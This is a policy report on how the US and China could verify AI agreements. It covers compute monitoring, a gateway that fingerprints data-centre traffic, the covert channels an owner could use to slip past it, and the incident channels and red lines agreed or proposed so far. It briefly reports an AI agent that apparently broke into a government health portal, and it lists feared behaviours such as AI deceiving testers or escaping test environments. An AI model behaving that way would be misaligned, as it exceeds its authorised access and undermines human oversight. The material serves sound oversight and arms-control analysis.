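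Military work is probably the hardest to check. A state might accept a sealed test of a commercial chatbot but refuse to let any foreign device near a system that plans air strikes. If the agreement exempted military data centres, a state could move its forbidden project into one, but the armed forces on both sides would have a strong reason to oppose an agreement that covered them. Disclosing the locations of data centres is a smaller obstacle, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept nuclear weapons.

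### Six layers

No single method is good enough, so Baker and colleagues combine them in six "layers". Each layer is a set of related methods that could, if fully developed, verify the whole agreement without the other five.

| Layer | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The clearest view of what a chip computes | Flaws in the hardware, and suppliers that one side doesn't trust |
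| Network taps | A check on the chips' own records | The best versions need new equipment |
| Power and other physical sensors, with repeated samples of work | Simple devices that fit existing chips | Imprecise, and inspectors need trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Little new technology needed | Depends on how loyal the staff are |
| Interviews with staff | Little new technology needed | People may lie well |
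| National intelligence | Works without the rival's permission | Hard for anyone else to confirm |

Combining the layers helps because they tend to fail for different reasons. A state might alter its chips to report being idle while they train a model, but a power meter would show that they were drawing heavy power. If the state disguised the power use as well, it would need engineers who knew about both tricks, and any of them might reveal the cheating. If three layers each had an independent 50 percent chance of exposing a violation, at least one would expose it about 88 percent of the time.

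The layers aren't completely independent, though. A small, closely watched team could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. A project is much harder to keep secret when more people know about it. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 300 people had a 1 percent chance of revealing a secret project, there would be a 95 percent chance that at least one of them did. With 20 people, the chance would be 18 percent. AI already does much of the programming at the leading companies, so a secret project may need fewer and fewer people.

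To encourage whistleblowing, Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see what their employer has declared, giving them regular private meetings with inspectors and paying for good information. But whistleblowing would be much more dangerous in some places than in others. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret government project to American inspectors would presumably risk an espionage charge, even if the agreement protected whistleblowers. An American with a security clearance might face one too. Intelligence agencies can look for violations without anyone's cooperation, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from them.

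### A gateway that neither side has to trust

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a detailed design for part of this system. The device monitors the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world, to stop the owner from doing secret work inside and getting the results out.

The device never gives inspectors the data itself. It gives them hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from data. Changing a single letter of the data changes the hash completely, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The process has five steps:

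1. All traffic in and out of the data centre passes through the device.
2. The device overwrites the parts of each message's address label that could carry a hidden signal, and it sends messages on a fixed schedule so that nobody can use pauses as a code.
3. It calculates hashes of the contents and sends only those to the inspectors.
4. The owner stores the full data.
5. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The owner must bring the matching data to a secure building, where computers check it against the hashes and repeat the work that supposedly produced it.

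A modest number of random checks is enough, however much traffic the data centre handles. If the owner has lied about 0.1 percent of the records, 3,200 random checks will find at least one lie with a probability of 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or 96 percent.

The two sides would struggle to agree on a processor they both trusted, because someone might have tampered with it while it was being designed or made. The design avoids this problem with optical splitters, pieces of glass that divide the light in a fibre between two cables. The owner gets a copy of everything that goes to the inspectors, so it can recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The inspectors can check the owner's parts of the device in the same way. Both sides rely on the physics of light instead of trusting each other's processors.

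Some fields in the address labels need random numbers. If one side chose these numbers alone, it could hide a message in them, so the two sides choose them together. Each picks a number and gives the other a sealed version, after which it can't change its choice. Then both reveal their numbers and combine them, writing 1 wherever the digits differ and 0 wherever they match. If one side picked 1011 and the other 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can control the result as long as it can't see the other's number before committing to its own.

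The largest remaining gap is in the model's own answers. Inspectors who repeat the work have to tolerate small rounding differences, as in the method that Rinberg and colleagues proposed for catching weight theft, and the owner can hide data in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues put the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second would leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. This assumes that the data centre runs at full capacity and that the owner controls every answer. By comparison, an owner who sent signals by faking hardware failures would need more than ten million years to send out the same model.

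Software that gives exactly the same result every time would close most of the gap. DeepSeek has published such software and says it is only slightly slower. But a secret project may not need to send out a whole model. It could use the model inside the data centre, perhaps to design a weapon or a better algorithm, and send out a page of instructions. The device also doesn't limit what goes into the data centre, and it is useless if the owner has another cable or a hidden radio. It doesn't cover undeclared data centres either.

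Nobody has yet tested the complete device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus a smaller sum for parts. Finding out whether the idea works would therefore cost a tiny fraction of the price of a frontier data centre.

### What is ready now

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. Some fall into more than one group because a simple version is ready but a secure one isn't. The table lists the main ones that help check compliance.

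| State of readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | On-site inspections, cloud companies' records, rough power monitoring, analysis of trade data |
| Needs engineering but no new science | Chip registers, location checks by software, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research | Trustworthy counting of operations on the chip, proof of a training run, sealed processors that record a chip's work |
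| Speculative | Chips that start a large run only when several governments approve it with digital keys |

The methods most useful for a treaty are mostly in the third row. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, so secret programmes may be further along. But Scher and Thiergart similarly found in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they studied needed years of research. They thought one type of sealed processor might take less than two years to design and test, and could then be installed in existing data centres. About 17 months later, Ansari reported that nobody had built one and tested it against physical attack.

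Ansari cites an estimate that features built into the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have the new chips. Work that began now would be finished between 2032 and 2034. He roughly estimates that the few companies that dominate chipmaking could lose their hold between 2032 and 2036, after which nobody could make every manufacturer include the features. Very little money has gone into the work so far. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for the best-known type of sealed processor.

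Koopmanschap and Barten ask which inspection task fails first as the limit on compute falls. Their answer is finding hidden chips, which gets less attention in the eight proposals than monitoring known sites. They think inspectors could still monitor known chips and track new ones under a low limit, though at a higher cost. Their comparison doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's inspections, or legal and commercial objections, so it shows what might be technically possible, not what either government would accept.

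Two governments that wanted to start checking quickly would have to rely on people where the technology wasn't ready. They could exchange lists of data centres, send inspectors, install cameras and question staff. Scher and Thiergart argue that this kind of access can often make up for missing devices. It would also expose far more information than a finished verification system would, so both governments would have to be quite frightened to agree to it.

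### Would imperfect checks be worth having?

Some critics think this approach measures the wrong thing. The AI researcher Sara Hooker, whom Ansari quotes, calls fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail" because the relationship between compute and risk keeps changing. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, describes AI compute as ordinary distributed computing and argues that governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best.

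Hooker's objection is strong against a number fixed in a treaty for ten years, but weaker if experts revise the limit regularly or the agreement also requires tests of what models can do. Mueller's objection doesn't yet fit the frontier, where training still takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. It would be much stronger if developers learned to train the best models on scattered, ordinary machines.

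A political objection may matter sooner, because the devices that would give inspectors the most confidence are also the ones that governments would find hardest to accept. Some could shut chips down remotely, and no government wants its rival to have that power over its economy. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any shutdown, but a state that expected to be outvoted would not be very reassured.

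The best reply to the sceptics is that checks don't have to be perfect to discourage cheating. Suppose a state would gain G if it cheated successfully and lose P if its rival caught it. It does better to comply if the chance of being caught is above

G / (G + P)

If a state would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by cheating undetected, inspectors need to catch half of all violations to deter it. If it would lose three times as much, a quarter is enough. Ansari applies similar reasoning to hardware. A national laboratory can probably defeat the protection on any single chip, but doing so on thousands of chips would take a great deal of work and may leave marks that inspectors find later. He is more worried about a hidden flaw that a state adds to every chip at the factory.

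A state that cheats with fewer chips can use a site that is harder to see, but it must keep the project secret for longer, which gives inspectors more chances to discover it. It could avoid detection by satellite by using 8,100 chips instead of 32,500, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then take a year instead of 90 days. If a rival had a 20 percent chance of discovering the project each month, the rival would discover the 90-day project about half the time and the year-long one 93 percent of the time.

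This reply is weakest for a state that expects superintelligence to give it a decisive strategic advantage. Such a state would put G very high, and it might not fear a penalty that its rival could impose only after losing. The checks would then have to expose the project early enough for someone to stop it. They would also produce false alarms, so the two governments would need a way to ask questions, demand an extra inspection or pause a suspect data centre before anyone considered sabotage.

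As chips and algorithms improve, more and more people will be able to do what only a few companies can do now, so Baker and colleagues don't claim that verification could enforce a fixed limit forever. They would have inspectors watch the most advanced projects so that governments could understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. On that view, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP that inspectors could enforce for only two or three years would still be useful if the two countries used the time well.

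## What agreements have been proposed, and what have Washington and Beijing agreed?

By early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to hold talks on AI, to set up a channel for AI incidents, and to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They had not agreed to limit what AI anyone may build. Others have proposed going much further, up to a worldwide halt on superintelligence, but neither government supports the more demanding proposals.

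### Warning each other about accidents

The least demanding proposal is for each government to tell the other when an AI system causes serious trouble. This requires no inspectors, and neither side has to slow its AI development. Liu Lina of Renmin University in Beijing says in *劉麗娜：AI或成中美元首會晤核心議題* that such a mechanism would be cheap and uncontroversial. She notes that the two countries' armed forces already have hotlines and rules for encounters at sea, but nothing for AI. Chris Lehane of OpenAI compares the idea to the "red telephone" between Moscow and Washington. That link was actually an encrypted telegraph line, which opened in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, according to CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026).

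A government can warn another about an AI incident only if it knows the incident happened. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents domestically, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. News of an incident can also be slow to emerge. CCTV News reports that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June, and that the company apologised publicly on 28 September.

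The experts who spoke to VOA had different incidents in mind. Triolo would expect a warning when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes research accidents from deliberate attacks, and thinks both leaders should quickly be told of anything affecting nuclear command systems. The 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents had a clearer trigger, covering any unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon.

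Hardly anyone objects to this proposal, but a government that reports an incident reveals a failure at one of its own laboratories, and perhaps what its best model can do. Each side may therefore not report the incidents that the other most needs to know about.

### Comparing safety tests

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side in AI talks, wants to go a little further. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri also suggests that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system.

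In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that the latest version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework lists models that improve themselves, deceive their testers or break out of test environments. American laboratories worry about the same things. But the framework is only guidance. China's binding rules let regulators inspect training data and algorithms, but they don't give an independent evaluator the continuing access to a laboratory that Amodei proposes.

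*Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help making biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Moonshot publishes its models' weights, so Americans would benefit if it tested them better. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials add that talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China would presumably learn similar things about the United States, and VOA reports that Trump doesn't want to share the American technological lead.

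### Shared terms and red lines

Before they can compare incidents or test results, the two governments need terms that mean the same thing in both countries. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, proposed starting there soon after the September summit. The Korean correspondent 최, in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, describes the proposal, which the South China Morning Post had reported. Liu Chong, who heads a CICIR centre on technology and strategy, wants common answers to questions such as these:

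- At what point does a model's ability to act on its own become dangerous?
- Which kinds of model behaviour count as a security incident?
- When is the risk high enough to slow or stop training?

Liu says that neither country would have to share its core technology or its models' weights, or change its industrial policy. He also wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks because most of their best models are closed. That would suit China, but his questions are still useful.

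The two governments worry about different things. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, focuses his warnings about AI on threats to political security, as Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’* reports. Bessent has suggested that later talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A fake video of a Chinese leader might count as a serious AI incident in Beijing but not in Washington.

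Red lines would go further, because each country would promise that its AI systems will never do certain things. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio signed a list of red lines in Beijing. They said that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its makers.

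CICIR's own experts disagree about this approach. Liu thinks AI changes too quickly for abstract red lines, so he would adjust the response as the risk changes. Li Yan, who directs CICIR's institute on technology and cybersecurity, wants red lines for high-risk behaviour (李, *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*). Before the summit, she also suggested that the two countries work through extreme-risk scenarios together (李, *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*). This would show both governments where their definitions differ before a real incident occurs.

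### Limits on training

Amodei wants democratic countries to agree on a slower pace first and then seek an agreement with China. The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare are more specific about enforcement. Seven include on-site inspectors, four would require approval before certain training runs start, and only two would cap chip production.

Both governments oppose slowing AI development. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). He has also called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering".

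Li describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. She writes that everyone moves faster as calls to slow down grow louder, because nobody wants to stop alone. Based on the game-theoretic models, it could instead be a stag hunt, in which each side would stop if it trusted the other to do the same. Neither government has publicly offered to test whether this is the case.

### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

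The strictest detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025.

| Question | Terms |
|---|---|
| Who joins? | A coalition led by the United States and China |
| What may nobody do? | Build superintelligence, train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or use more than 10²³ FLOP to improve a finished one |
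| What about research? | Members ban work that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify |
| Where are the chips? | Any group more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a monitored facility |
| What if inspectors can't tell what a chip is doing? | The owner switches it off, and inspectors check that it stays off |
| What about new chips? | Inspectors follow them from the factory, and any factory they can't track stops production |
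| What about non-members? | They can't buy chips or chipmaking equipment from members, or rent members' computing power |
| What happens to violators? | Sanctions come first, with sabotage or military attack on AI hardware as a last resort |

Training GPT-4 took about 21 times the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody could legally train another model like it. The chip rule helps enforce the limit, because a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be too slow to exceed it in any reasonable time. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

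The treaty would stop new models from getting better, but people could still use existing ones, including dangerous models whose developers have published the weights. Kimi K3, for example, fits on ten H200s, which is below the treaty's threshold for monitoring.

The hidden chips are a bigger weakness. A secret training run at the limit needs only about 325 H100s for 90 days, and satellites would almost certainly not find such a site. If a million H100-equivalent chips are unaccounted for, they could fill about 3,000 such sites. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if members track every new chip, they have to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins. After that, the hidden stock would age and weaken, but better algorithms could make it more dangerous in the meantime.

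Members could also use force against a non-member that tried to build superintelligence. This resembles MAIM, except that the members would agree on the forbidden acts in advance and inspectors would supply some of the evidence. The threat is fairly credible against a small country with no nuclear weapons. But if China or the United States broke the agreement, the other would still have to decide whether to attack data centres in a nuclear-armed country.

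Campaigners such as the Future of Life Institute want to prohibit superintelligence but may not support every term of this draft. Amodei opposes a full pause. Scher and colleagues themselves say the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

### What arms control suggests

Supporters of an AI treaty often point to nuclear agreements. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects their nuclear sites. Inspection is possible because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce and can be weighed and measured. But Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and the inspectors learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the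 treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

Advanced chips also come from a few factories, so a similar system could track new ones. But millions of chips already exist, and most do harmless commercial work. The treaty also let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and forbade them to everyone else. China is unlikely to accept a similar division in AI. Liu Lina already complains that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule ranked countries by loyalty to Washington.

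The START treaties between Washington and Moscow limited both sides' long-range weapons. The first, signed in 1991, allowed each side 1,600 missiles and bombers, which were large enough for satellites to count and which inspectors could confirm on the ground. Under New START, inspectors could also count the warheads on a missile while covers hid the design. The sealed building that Baker and colleagues propose for AI models would also give inspectors an answer without revealing secret information. The largest data centres are as easy to find as missile bases. However, a missile's purpose is obvious, whereas a data centre can run models for customers one week and train a forbidden one the next. Inspections also need continuing political goodwill. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

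The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without inspectors. The Soviet Union had joined it but still ran an enormous secret weapons programme. Violations are hard to detect because vaccine factories use much of the same equipment as weapons laboratories, a small team can do dangerous work, and a few microbes can grow into a large supply. Countries tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected the draft rules in 2001, arguing that they would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats.

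A limit on the largest training runs resembles START because inspectors can look for big facilities. A ban on research, or on misuse of published weights, is much closer to the Biological Weapons Convention. The draft by Scher and colleagues needs both kinds of rule. As better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model, the agreement will depend more on the second kind, which is harder for inspectors to check.

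### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments agreed to discuss AI after Xi Jinping and President Biden met near San Francisco in November 2023. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. CCTV News says they discussed technological risks and global governance, while MacCarthy and Schonander say the meeting focused on military uses. MacCarthy and Schonander also say that unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University, which started in 2019, helped prepare for the official ones.

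In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The nuclear statement is still the clearest limit on AI that both governments have publicly endorsed. It covers only the final decision, so it doesn't stop either side from using AI in the systems that warn of an attack, where a mistake could mislead the person deciding.

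When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI. In Washington in September, they agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House published its account late on 25 September, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the next day. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the American account.

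| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Warnings | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI incidents |
| Terminology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | Uses "AI" throughout |

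The commitments are nearly identical, but the two governments describe the agreement on terminology differently. On 29 September, Trump ordered the US government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name, and that Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this. Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'* reports that a Chinese spokesperson said only that China "respects the phrase used by the US side". The difference could matter in a treaty, because a ban on superintelligence might cover every chatbot under the US government's new terminology.

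None of these statements is a treaty, and none is legally binding. The Chinese list includes no penalties, no inspections and no date for opening the incident channel. Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. It is also unclear whether the channel is running yet. Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society told CCTV News in early October that he understood it was, but in his speech on 10 November Bessent said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it.

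The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Analysts in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* called the summit's steps important because working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations was less hopeful. VOA quotes him as saying that these limited results may be close to the most the current relationship can support, partly because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

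### What Bessent said about military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would extend the Lima statement well beyond nuclear weapons, but Bessent's account is the only source for it.

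Bessent also described the commitment in three ways during the interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI shouldn't be autonomous in "major military actions", and finally that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that chose and attacked a single vehicle by itself would break the first version but perhaps not the other two.

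"Involved" is also vague. CCTV News, citing CNN, reports that an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot that misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. American forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer checked and found the mistake. A human had been involved from the start, so boarding the ship would probably have satisfied the rule Bessent described. A useful rule would specify what the human has to check and how much time they must have to do it.

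### Xi's brakes and Trump's guardrails

Xi sounds much more willing than Trump to coordinate. At the Washington summit, Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control, and he called for joint action against its misuse. His foreign minister, Wang Yi, has said that one should fit the brakes before taking to the road. Trump said at the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported.

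The actual difference is smaller, because Xi hasn't offered to slow Chinese development. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that Chen listed six principal risks from AI, including a threat to the security of China's political system. For Beijing, keeping AI under control therefore also means keeping the Communist Party in power. China wants the United Nations to be central to governing AI and has proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation. These plans would give China more influence over the rules but don't commit it to any limit on training.

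American policy is also less consistent than Trump's statements suggest. Trump resists new guardrails, while his treasury secretary, Bessent, negotiates with China about testing and human control. Bessent sees no conflict, because he thinks the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay ahead. Liu Lina argues that talking about shared risks while cutting off chips destroys the trust such talks need. The Commerce Department announced its limits on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

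On 24 November, Caixin still described the next round of the AI dialogue as due that month, and it's unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi plan to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have tariff cuts to settle. Their trade truce runs out on 10 January (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).
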